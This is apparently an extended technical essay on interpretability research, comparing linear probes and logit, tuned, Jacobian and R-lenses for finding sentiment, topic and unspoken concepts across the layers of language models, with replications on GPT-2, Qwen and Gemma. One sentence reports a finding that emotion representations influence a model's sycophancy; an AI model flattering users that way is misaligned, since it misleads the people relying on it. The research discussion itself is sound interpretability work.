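The average, maximum and minimum of the input embeddings are the same for both sentences, so no classifier can use them to tell the sentences apart. If a probe separates many such pairs at an early layer, the model must have begun to combine the words by then.

The first block already brings in context, so early states carry more than the identity of individual words. Still, each early state is close to its own token, and a pooled probe can classify a text by the words it contains. Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and with two fine-tuned classifiers, but neither comparison measures how much of the accuracy comes from the words alone. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) trained probes to identify the news source mentioned in a search query. The first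 layers did better than the middle ones, which the paper attributes to the source's name being in the query. Its baseline was a simple text match that used no model. The equivalent for sentiment would be a classifier based on word counts, trained on the same reviews as the probe.

Sarcasm can provide another kind of matched test. "What a triumph" might follow an account of a sold-out premiere or of an audience walking out. If the probe reads only the states of the shared sentence, any difference between the two cases must come from the preceding context. Di Palma and colleagues suggest extending their method to sarcasm detection but did not test this.

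*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for subject matter by describing the same event in matched positive and negative texts, while varying factors such as tone and intended audience. A probe therefore can't succeed by recognising that some events are usually bad, although the paired texts can still differ in their evaluative words. The differences between the paired representations contained a shared sentiment direction and a remainder that depended on usage, so a probe trained on one style of writing may miss some of the sentiment in another.

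### Information the model may never use

Another objection is that probes can find information that the model doesn't use. In Di Palma and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B classified 72% of SST-2 sentences correctly when asked directly, whereas the best probe on its states reached 94.5%. The model's states may contain sentiment information that it doesn't use when it answers. But the probe was also trained on 6,920 labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learned from them.

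A flexible probe could do the computation itself. In the earlier example of a state that stores polarity and negation as separate numbers, a small neural network could learn to multiply them before the model does, but a linear probe could not. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reports that some researchers prefer linear probes because they are less prone to memorising their training data, while others reply that a model may encode some properties in a form that no linear probe can separate. For negation, the limitation of a linear probe is useful because the probe's success suggests that the model has already combined polarity and negation.

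One reply to the objection is to run a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe scores 95% on the real property and 90% on the random labels, most of its success on the real property could be memorisation. If it scores only 55% on the random labels, the real property must be easier to find in the states.

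When each label belongs to a whole review, a good control task would assign every word a random positive or negative value and label each review by the sum of its words' values. A probe that did well on this task would be able to learn arbitrary word values, and its success on real sentiment might come from the same ability. Shuffling the labels among reviews would reveal little about memorisation, because any probe's accuracy on new reviews would fall to chance.

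Another reply is to intervene on the model, as Tigges and colleagues did. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) did so with a stricter control for the size of the intervention. They worked at one middle layer in each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and found directions for eight emotions by averaging the states of texts with each emotion label. A probe given only a text's eight emotion scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one.

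They then removed the part of each state that lay along the emotion directions and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. Removing the same number of directions can change a state by very different amounts, so they adjusted the removal strength to make the changes about the same size. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On SST-2, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

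These losses are small for directions that predict sentiment so well. But the model may store the same information along other directions, or recover it in later layers, so a small loss doesn't mean it never uses sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found much larger effects, but they chose a direction for its influence on the answer and removed it at every layer. Their random directions probably changed the states much less than the sentiment direction did, which would exaggerate the difference between their effects.

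Other interventions affect what models write. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Khan and colleagues cite its finding that these influence the model's preferences and sycophancy. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) reports making Llama 3.2 3B express any of six basic emotions with over 99% accuracy, without instructions in the prompt. This shows that internal representations can control the emotion a model expresses, but the model could use different directions to represent the sentiment of a review it reads.

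Interventions in early layers are also limited because their effects carry into later layers. Changing the sentiment of "awful" at the first layer will affect everything that later layers compute from that word, including the meaning of "not awful". A large effect would therefore show that the model uses the word's sentiment, but not that it has accounted for the negation by that layer.

### Topic, lexical sentiment and contextual sentiment

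There is little layer-by-layer evidence for topic. The best indication that topic is easy to detect comes from *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), a study of diffusion language models, which fill in all the words of a text together over many steps. The researchers looked for internal features that distinguished sports news from business news, or positive film reviews from negative ones. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between sports and business news on the topic features was two to three times as large as the gap between positive and negative reviews on the sentiment features. This doesn't show how early topic appears in the layers, and it may not carry over to models that write one word at a time.

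The bag-of-words argument makes it very likely that early layers contain topic information when a text has words such as "goalkeeper" or "shareholders", because averaged embeddings can already separate many such texts. It doesn't follow that any single early state contains the topic of the whole passage, which a lens would have to read at one position. It also doesn't follow that an early layer has computed a topic that none of the words reveals, as in the sentence about the credits.

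The evidence for lexical sentiment in early layers is much stronger. Tigges and colleagues separated positive from negative tokens in the first layer. They also added multiples of the sentiment direction to GPT-2 small's first-layer states while it continued a positive review. The more they pushed in the negative direction, the more negative the continuations became, and the text stayed reasonably coherent. Sentiment is therefore present from the first layer in a form that later layers can use.

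The early layers have quite possibly not finished computing contextual sentiment. Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment of individual words in "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first couple of layers of GPT-2 small, "fail" and "doubt" were negative and "like" was positive. A few layers later, all three had changed sign. Since the words moved in opposite directions, a general drift towards one end of the scale can't explain the change. The k-means direction showed a reversal between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of 27 similar examples. The first third of this model ends at layer 4, so the test doesn't establish how many reversals were complete by then.

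The summaries at punctuation and other neutral tokens also seem to form about a third of the way through the layers or later. In GPT-2 small, the main attention heads that write a review's sentiment to the later word "movie" are in the eighth of 12 layers. In Pythia 2.8B, the most important head that reads the party preference from a comma is in the thirteenth of 32 layers, so the comma must contain at least some of that preference after 12 layers (38% of the model's depth). This information may just be lexical sentiment that attention has copied from "loves" or "hates".

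A linear probe trained on ordinary reviews can't establish whether a layer represents the sentiment of a whole sentence, because the probe may succeed by recognising evaluative words. If a probe fails on negated and reordered sentences at 20% of a model's depth but succeeds at 50%, the most natural explanation is that the model combines the words between those depths. An early readout of "terrible" for "not awful" would then accurately reflect what the model has computed by that layer.

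## How early each lens returns meaningful words

A probe can find sentiment in a model's first layer, but that doesn't show how early a lens returns words about the text. The spider prompt on Gemma-3-4b gives a first indication. The logit lens returned "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. With the Jacobian lens, *J-Space* reports "spiders" at layer 21. The word ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, and "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. The Jacobian lens therefore returned the word at about 62% of the model's depth instead of 76%, still well past the first third.

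### Six sets of prompts with a known unspoken word

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a concept that is neither in the text nor the next word of the output. They used only single-token concepts and decided in advance which word to look for and at which position.

The examples below come from the post *R-Lens*, which used similar prompts for every set except order of operations. The last column gives the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' results.

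| Prompt set | Example | Unspoken word | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | "Mars" | modest |
| Association | Strangers whisper about a woman and film her | "fame" | modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "big", asked in Spanish | "small" | substantial |
| Order of operations | Arithmetic with more than one step | an intermediate result | substantial |
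| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | "dog" | substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | "restaurant" | substantial |

A lens recovers a word "at k" if the word is among its top k tokens in at least one layer. Pass@k is the share of words that the lens recovers at k, so if it recovers 30 of 50 words in its top ten, pass@10 is 0.6. To avoid relying on a single k, the researchers plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1.

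If k runs from 1 to 1,000, a word whose best rank is r adds about 1 − log r / log 1,000 to the average. This is 1 for a rank of 1, two-thirds for a rank of 10 and one-third for a rank of 100. A score of 0.5 could mean that the best rank is typically around 32, or that the lens ranks half the words first and never places the others in its top 1,000.

The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets, and the tuned lens had the lowest. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets, where the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to return the concept.

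Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On the multihop prompts, removing the state's component along the Jacobian lens vector changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing its component along the other lenses' vectors. They also swapped the coordinates of two concepts, such as two planets, and checked whether the model gave the answer that fits the new concept. Swaps along Jacobian lens vectors succeeded more often in all three model sizes they tested. The Jacobian lens's higher readout scores therefore probably don't come only from returning more plausible-looking words.

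However, these scores count a word whichever layer it appears in, so they provide little information about early layers. Counting every layer also gives a lens more chances to succeed by luck. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 25 independent random lists, a given word has a 0.5% chance of reaching the top ten at least once, but a 40% chance of reaching the top 1,000. Real layers are not independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but successes at large values of k are still weak evidence.

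None of the six sets tests topic or sentiment either. The association set comes closest, because the concept belongs to a whole passage and no single word names it, as in the sentence about the credits. The Jacobian lens had only a modest lead on this set and one other. The typo set is much less relevant, since "restaurant" is the input word with its spelling corrected.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated their experiment on tense, this time with tone, reading the workspace layers (about 38% to 92% of the model's depth). As with tense, the name of the tone appeared at several positions when the task was to name it, but at few or none when the task was to give the next word. So a lens that reliably returns "Mars" may still fail to return a word for a reviewer's attitude.

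### Agreement between the lenses by depth

The same researchers compared the lenses at each layer on ordinary text that they had not used for fitting. For each pair of lenses, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the same token, the KL divergence between the readouts, and how often the top tokens matched.

| Depth | Similarity of Jacobian and logit lens vectors | Matching top tokens | Readouts |
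|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | near 0 | almost none, for any pair | noise from all three lenses |
| 38–58% | rises to about 0.7 | few | the Jacobian lens begins to return unspoken words, and the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | high | increasing | the logit lens returns many of the same words, while the tuned lens shows the output |
| Above 92% | approaches 1 | nearly all | all three converge on the next token |

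The gaps between the ranges come from sampling 25 layers about four percentage points apart, so 33% and 38% are neighbouring measurements. In the first third of the layers, the logit and tuned lenses had similar vectors, but the tuned lens's bias term made their readouts differ.

In the middle layers too, similar vectors can give different readouts. By 58% depth, the Jacobian and logit lens vectors had a similarity of about 0.7, but their top tokens seldom matched. At that similarity, about half of each vector's squared length comes from a component perpendicular to the other vector, which is enough to change the ranking when thousands of tokens have similar scores.

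Disagreement in the first third doesn't prove that every lens fails there, because one could still be right. But Gurnee and colleagues also describe the Jacobian lens's readouts in roughly that range as "noisy and largely uninterpretable". Their introduction says that the lens uncovers meaningful information in "earlier layers" where the logit lens fails. The comparison by depth shows that these are mainly the layers 38% to 58% of the way through the model, which is earlier than the logit lens's useful range but not early overall. Barez and colleagues also give 38% to 92% as the most informative range, but they take it from the same study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their survey doesn't independently confirm it.

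The first readable words are often general. On the planet question, the Jacobian lens returned "color" near the start of the workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red". Below 58% depth, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a mental arithmetic prompt, both lenses returned "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens returned "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers.

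"Color" and "arithmetic" are closer to topics than "Mars" and "nine". If the same order held for ordinary passages, a lens would show the topic before more specific conclusions, but only from just after the first third of the network. These examples are weak evidence that the order holds generally, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the other lenses' weaknesses, and the published comparison starts in the early middle of the network.

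### Fitted lenses for open models

Researchers without access to Claude can test the Jacobian lens on open models. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models' internal states, was hosting the lens for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The site also offered fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

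These lenses were made in different ways. The Llama 3.1 8B lens in *jspace-lenses* uses 1,000 prompts. A different collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, covers four Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B and uses only 75 to 100 passages from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

A lens is also specific to one set of weights. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a paper about language-model agents that give in to a majority, applies the logit and Jacobian lenses side by side to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Neuronpedia had fitted its Gemma lens to the base model, but the experiment used the instruction-tuned version, so the researchers fitted a new lens to that version on 100 WikiText sequences. They kept Neuronpedia's lens as a secondary check. Without the new lens, a poor readout might have come from the mismatch between the two versions of Gemma.

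### The six sets on a small Qwen model

*The Jacobian lens*, a page on a personal website, reports a rerun of the six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model. Fitting the lens on 100 WikiText prompts took about 11 hours on a laptop. The rerun covers only readouts, not interventions, and does not include a tuned lens.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
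| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens again scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets. Its score was double the logit lens's on multihop questions, where Gurnee and colleagues found only a modest lead, but barely higher on poetry, where they found a substantial one. Both lenses recovered almost nothing on association, the set most like reading a passage's topic. Such a small model may not form those concepts at all, in which case no lens could find them.

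The rerun also measured, by depth, the share of unspoken words that the Jacobian lens ranked higher than the logit lens did. This share was 0.158 in the early layers, began to rise around layer 6 or 7 (25% to 29% of the depth), and peaked at 0.595 at layer 17 (71%).

If both lenses had ranked words at random, each would have won about half the time. The Jacobian lens's share of 0.158 suggests that the logit lens usually did better in the early layers, unless very low ranks counted as ties. Either way, the Jacobian lens's advantage came from later layers. The website describes the first third of the layers as noisy for both lenses and hides layers 1 to 5 by default.

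### Earlier words in other open models

*JLence*, a personal code repository, contains tests on two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models, using Jacobians averaged over short texts. One prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The table shows how each lens ranked "Paris", with 0 as the top rank.

| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens noisy until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | rank 2–4 by layers 7–13 (25–46%) | about layer 22 (79%) |
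| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | rank 11–61 by layers 8–10 (29–36%) | about layer 22 (79%) |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26 | rank about 89 by layers 7–8 (27–31%) | about layer 18 (69%) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 42 | rank 0 by layer 25 (60%) | layer 31 (74%) |

In the three smaller models, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" fairly high by about a third of the way through the layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" was at or near the top at layer 6, about 21% of the way through. These readouts appear much earlier than the workspace layers in Claude.

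But this is a single prompt, and "Paris" is the word the model is about to output. The model could also get "Paris" directly from "Eiffel Tower", without working out the country first. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2b, "Paris" ranks too low in the early layers to appear in a top-ten list, so a person browsing the readouts would miss it.

The R-lens has produced still earlier examples. *R-Lens* reports these cases:

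- At "sushi", the R-lens returned "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens.
- At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", it returned "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20.
- At "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.
- In a text that briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, "physicists" was in its top ten from about layer 6 to layer 17, but the Jacobian lens didn't return it.

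Other early R-lens readouts were close to the current word, such as "fifth" after "fourth". The Jacobian lens's early lists contained more unrelated fragments, which the post calls "trash tokens".

These examples are relevant to topic because "Japan" and "physicists" partly indicate what a text is about. The lens's developers picked them as illustrations. Most depend on a single word or name, so they are the topical equivalent of lexical sentiment. "Basketball" requires a little context, because the model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan". None requires the model to infer a topic from a whole passage, as the sentence about the credits does.

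### Architecture, size or the choice of measure?

Someone in an online discussion remarked that the Jacobian lens helps on some architectures and does nothing on others, regardless of model size. Someone replied that some models might keep the same directions from layer to layer, which would leave the lens with nothing to correct.

The published evidence is about the logit lens, which works better on GPT-2 than on models such as GPT-Neo. Differences in training might explain this more than architecture does, because GPT-Neo's design is very close to GPT-2's. The Jacobian lens has less room to improve on the logit lens in models where the logit lens already works.

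The results in *JLence* suggest that which lens does better depends on model size. The developer measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own next-word prediction. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens was ahead in the middle and later layers, with a match rate of 0.107 against 0.027 at layer 19 (68% depth). It was also ahead in Gemma-2-9b from layer 19 to layer 26 (45% to 62% depth), with rates of 0.11 to 0.14 against 0.062 to 0.080, although the logit lens overtook it near the output.

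The two Qwen models differ in size and in their embeddings, which are tied only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Tying alone can't explain the Qwen results, however, because Gemma-2-9b also has tied embeddings, and the Jacobian lens returned meaningful words earlier than the logit lens in that model.

The choice of measure may matter more than architecture or size. In the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which is smaller than any of these, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on unspoken words in all six sets. The Jacobian lens had trouble in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the task there was matching the next word. None of these experiments compares architectures while keeping size, training data and measure the same.

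### The failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner in the field tested both lenses on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). A simple error in the calculation is unlikely, because replacing J_l with the identity gave exactly the logit lens and the calculated derivatives agreed with numerical ones to within one part in a million.

The first test used 60 held-out prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-word prediction. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. It gave the prediction a median rank in the thousands in the early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The exception, layer 0, is doubtful because the published ranks are 221 for the Jacobian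 lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would make the Jacobian lens slightly worse there too.

The original fit used 30 sequences, versus 1,000 in Anthropic's default recipe. Refitting on 150 made little difference, and the median rank stayed above 1,000 for the first seven layers. Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten prompts to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, so a shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the high ranks.

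Early layers need more data. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of GPT-2 medium, found about four times as much estimation error at layer 4 as at layer 20. The error fell with the square root of the number of prompts, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to match layer 20's accuracy.

Leaving out the first positions of each sequence made a much larger difference. In the beginner's tests, the Jacobian lens's average median rank in early layers improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. It still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. But each step cut the rank by a factor of more than four, with no sign of levelling off, so the tests don't show how much a longer skip would have narrowed the gap. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from skipping the first tokens on Sonnet 4.5.

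### Common words and outlier dimensions

The replication also found that much of the logit lens's early success came from favouring common words. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned constant vector, so both lenses add an amount to each token's score that depends on the token but not on the text. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount correlated with the log of the token's frequency (r = 0.656).

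Removing the constant worsened the median rank of the next word at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens did worse than chance there. It still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

The model adds this constant after dividing by the size of the state, so comparing word-set scores between texts removes it completely. The constant would still distort a list of top tokens.

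Another experiment kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l. The Jacobian lens then appeared to outperform the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all generic filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. Its score had improved because it returned common tokens almost regardless of the text. The remaining entries belonged to two of the three dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have abnormally large values. A sentiment test that reported only an average rank could be misleading in the same way, and checking how much the readouts differ between texts would help detect this.

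*Anthropic's J-Lens* also found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at matching GPT-2 medium's next word. It attributes this to the strongest directions of the matrix J_l, which amplify a state about ten times as much as the residual path does and favour grammar and punctuation over content. It proposes replacing J_l with J_l + λI, where λ sets how much of the original state to add back. This improved the results in all layers, and at layer 12 of 24 the adjusted lens scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens.

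Some improvement was to be expected, because the adjusted lens becomes the logit lens as λ grows. Only the extra 0.019 suggests that the Jacobian adds useful information, and the analysis covers one small model and sometimes only 32 samples. The adjustment also targets next-word accuracy, so it may not help a lens find topic or sentiment.

### What the choice of measure explains

Predicting the next word is a poor test of the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found that their lens did the worst of the three. Through most of the network, its KL divergence from the model's prediction was larger than even the logit lens's. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they designed the lens to show intermediate steps such as "Mars", not the eventual answer. The first GPT-2 test is therefore broadly consistent with Anthropic's results.

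The replication's test on future tokens is harder to dismiss. It measured how well each lens, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, predicted the tokens one to five positions ahead. This should have favored the Jacobian lens, which averages a state's effects over later positions. A review of the paper, written at Anthropic's request, even attributes most of that lens's measured lead over the logit lens to its inclusion of future tokens. But the Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, by about 8 to 9 nats (units of log-probability), which means the logit lens gave the correct tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as much probability.

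Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would give a loss of 10.8 nats. The Jacobian lens did worse than this unless the logit lens's loss was below about 3 nats, which is implausible several tokens ahead. In GPT-2 medium, the gap between the two lenses was smaller, 5.0 nats for the first token and about 7.2 from the third onward.

Part of the gap may come from the kind of word being predicted. Many of the next five tokens in ordinary text are commas or words like "the", and a lens that favours concepts would give them little probability. The test didn't score content words separately, so it can't show whether the Jacobian lens ranked topic-related words higher. Layer 9 is also 75% of the way through GPT-2 small, where the logit lens is most reliable. Neither GPT-2 analysis included the six sets of unspoken words, so it is unclear whether the Jacobian lens finds such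 words earlier than the logit lens in that model.

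## Whether an empty early readout means the content is absent

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens returns little that makes sense in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. The early layers may hold no content that the model could put into words, because such content takes several layers of processing to form. Or they may hold such content in a geometry that the lens can't read.

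A lens always ranks the whole vocabulary, so an "empty" early readout is one in which no token stands out. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero when scores follow a bell curve and large when a few scores lie far above the others. It stayed near zero through the first third of the layers. They also counted how many lens vectors help to describe a state better than random directions do. The count was near zero in the early layers and about 25 in the middle ones. Both statistics depend on the lens's vectors, so they would be near zero whether the state lacked the content or the vectors pointed the wrong way.

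The early layers can't be literally empty, since probes find lexical sentiment there in smaller models and changing it affects what GPT-2 writes. But Gurnee and colleagues count only content that is linearly accessible, that affects the model's behaviour and that the model could verbalise. The early sentiment direction meets the first two conditions, so the open question is whether the model could verbalise it.

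### Signs of a fault in the lens

In the early layers, a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions accounts for most of the differences among the Jacobian lens vectors for different tokens, whereas in the middle layers these vectors spread over most of the dimensions. According to Gurnee and colleagues, this is why the early vectors are nearly at right angles to those of the logit lens. As a hypothetical example, if the early vectors lay within 40 of 4,096 dimensions, a typical logit lens vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with even the closest direction in those 40 dimensions.

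An extreme case shows how a collapse affects the readouts. Suppose the average Jacobian responded to only one direction b and wrote to only one direction a:

J_l h = (b · h) a

If the lens read only one direction, b, of the activation h, RMS normalisation would remove the size of b · h and leave only its sign. The lens could then return only two ranked lists of tokens, one the reverse of the other, whatever the text was about. With a few more directions it could return more lists, but a topic or sentiment stored outside those directions would still not affect the readout.

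The collapse may not be an error. If most directions in an early state had no consistent tendency to make the model say any particular word, even an accurate average derivative would be small along them. Comparing the average with the Jacobians of single texts would help settle this. If the model responds along many directions on single texts and only the average is narrow, averaging has discarded the rest. The existing evidence is mixed. The large differences that Ostrow and colleagues found were halfway through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts's results suggest that the model's own response to early changes is narrow, but their analysis left out attention between words.

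Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens vectors of different layers. For each layer, they measured the similarity between every pair of word vectors, then compared these similarity patterns across layers. The layers fell into an early block covering about the first third, a long middle block and a short late one. They acknowledge that this pattern fits either explanation. Some of the similarity within the early block may also come from overlap between the Jacobians, since those at 10% and 20% of the model's depth both include the last 80% of the network.

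An unfinished independent analysis of Gemma 4 31B found similar blocks but raised doubts about the early one. The strongest early directions each slightly raised the scores of a vast number of tokens, including many that never appeared in the analyst's sample of text. The analyst switched to a measure based on the words the model tends to predict and concluded that the similarity among Gemma's early layers was spurious. It isn't known whether the same is true of Claude.

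The R-lens, which reads the same states, gives more direct evidence that the Jacobian lens can miss content. It returned "Japan" at "sushi" twelve layers before the Jacobian lens did, so the association must have been present in a state where the Jacobian lens failed to show it, though this is a single hand-picked example.

### How averaging can cancel a real effect

At 10% of a model's depth, the Jacobian lens uses a single matrix, averaged over many texts, to represent the remaining 90% of the network. An effect that is strong in every text can therefore cancel out in the average if its sign varies between texts.

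Suppose a direction in an early state marks emphasis, as "utterly" and "truly" do. In a favourable review, a small step along it raises the score of "great" by 2. In a hostile review, the same step lowers the score of "great" by 2. If the two kinds of review are equally common in the texts used to fit the lens, the average effect is

½ × (+2) + ½ × (−2) = 0

The lens vector for "great" then has no component along the emphasis direction, so emphasis doesn't affect the lens's readout, although it changes the score by 2 in every review. If 70% of the reviews were favourable, the average effect would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. Emphasis would then make the readout mildly more positive in every review, including hostile ones, where it actually lowers the score.

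An effect further from the output passes through more layers that can reverse its sign. Suppose each later layer independently reverses the effect in 5% of texts and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each layer then multiplies the average effect across texts by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The average falls to 35% of its original size after 10 layers and to 4% after 30, even though the effect keeps its full strength in each text. Real layers are not independent, but the calculation is consistent with the finding in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the lens's errors are larger further from the output.

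The final normalisation then makes the loss hard to notice. It rescales whatever remains after the averaging to a standard size, so the lens gives irrelevant words high scores instead of returning relevant words with low scores.

Cancellation could more easily hide emphasis, negation or sarcasm, whose effects depend on the surrounding words, than the sentiment of words like "awful". As in the earlier example of negation, averaging should weaken the effect of such words without removing it. If an early readout shows no trace even of lexical sentiment, cancellation is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

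### A change in the model at about the same depth

The main evidence that the model itself changes about a third of the way through comes from an experiment that can be measured without a lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one word was a blend of two country names. They replaced the word's input embedding with

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries. If B is China and A is France, the word is "China" at α = 0 and "France" at α = 1, and in between it is neither. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with α running from 0 to 1 in each.

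At every layer, the researchers recorded the state h at the blended word and measured how far it had moved from the pure-B state towards the pure-A state:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α, so a blend that was 70% France gave a state about 70% of the way to France. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at some threshold in α, so a blend gave a state close to that of one country.

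The commitment developed over a range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This width would be 0.8 if the share equaled α. The width fell steeply between 21% and 42% of the model's depth, with much of the change in the first third of the model. The part of the state along the two countries' lens vectors sharpened somewhat earlier than the rest. For the most ambiguous blends, that part had mostly settled on one country by about halfway through the model, while much of the remaining state had not. The country it settled on varied between sentences.

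In the first draft of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suggested a related test, showing the model an image at gradually increasing contrast. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness predicts that information enters a shared workspace in an all-or-none way, which they call ignition. The draft said that ignition in the model "remains to be fully demonstrated". They later added that the blended-word results show ambiguity in the initial layers giving way to an all-or-none choice.

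The blend test varies which country the word names, while the contrast test varies how strong the evidence is for one thing. A mildly disappointed review is more like a low-contrast image than a blend of two countries, because it gives weak evidence of a single opinion.

The blended-word experiment makes it unlikely that the boundary near 38% is purely an artefact of the lens, but it is much weaker evidence that the early layers hold nothing the model could output as words. An early state that is 70% of the way from China to France contains information about both countries, in a form that a simple linear measure can detect. This measure also can't show when the model forms a concept in ordinary text, which has no blended words, because the share for an unambiguous "France" is 1 at every layer.

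In the very earliest layers, the Jacobian lens ranked neither country highly. A few layers later, but before the 38% mark, the right country began to appear for unblended words. By 38%, one of the two countries appeared even for the most ambiguous blends. The early lens can therefore still distinguish one country from another, despite any collapse.

But the country it returns is the word in the text, so the readout may only repeat that word. An early readout would show more than word identity if it changed with the word's meaning while the spelling stayed the same. For example, "Jordan" could follow either "My sister has always wanted to visit" or "Michael". If the early readout contained countries after the first phrase and basketball words after the second, the model would already have used the context. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a comparison for these layers.

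The sharp commitment also suggests another way the lens could fail. The lens measures the effects of very small changes, so it can miss a large effect that appears only near a threshold. Suppose the share in a later layer follows a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve, with its threshold at α = 0.5 and a width of 0.2. Replacing one country with the other changes the share by 1. But ordinary words lie at the two ends of the curve, where its slope is only about 0.0004. A derivative measured there would suggest that the choice of country hardly matters. The experiment didn't test whether this affects the early lens vectors, but the sharp commitment is a reason to distrust early derivatives, even though it also seems to support late formation.

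### Properties the model uses without naming them

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations, both about content the model could put into words. A third possibility is that the model uses a property without its name appearing in the lens, even in layers where the lens works well, as it did with tense.

The tense experiment was one of a series in which Gurnee and colleagues put different questions before the same passage. In another, the passage led up to an adjective. When asked to predict the next word, the model correctly chose the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the top ten at any position in the passage. When the question asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. Dialect, register and grammatical number gave similar results. For example, the model used "colour" to continue a passage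 in British spelling, but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions unless the question asked for it.

The question came before the passage in these experiments, so the model could process the passage differently in the two cases. The experiments therefore don't show that a single state held a property the lens didn't name. A related experiment with a probe comes closer to showing this. The researchers found a direction that separated past-tense text from other text, then removed the part that lens vectors could account for. A past-tense sentence moved the state by six standard deviations along the remaining direction, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

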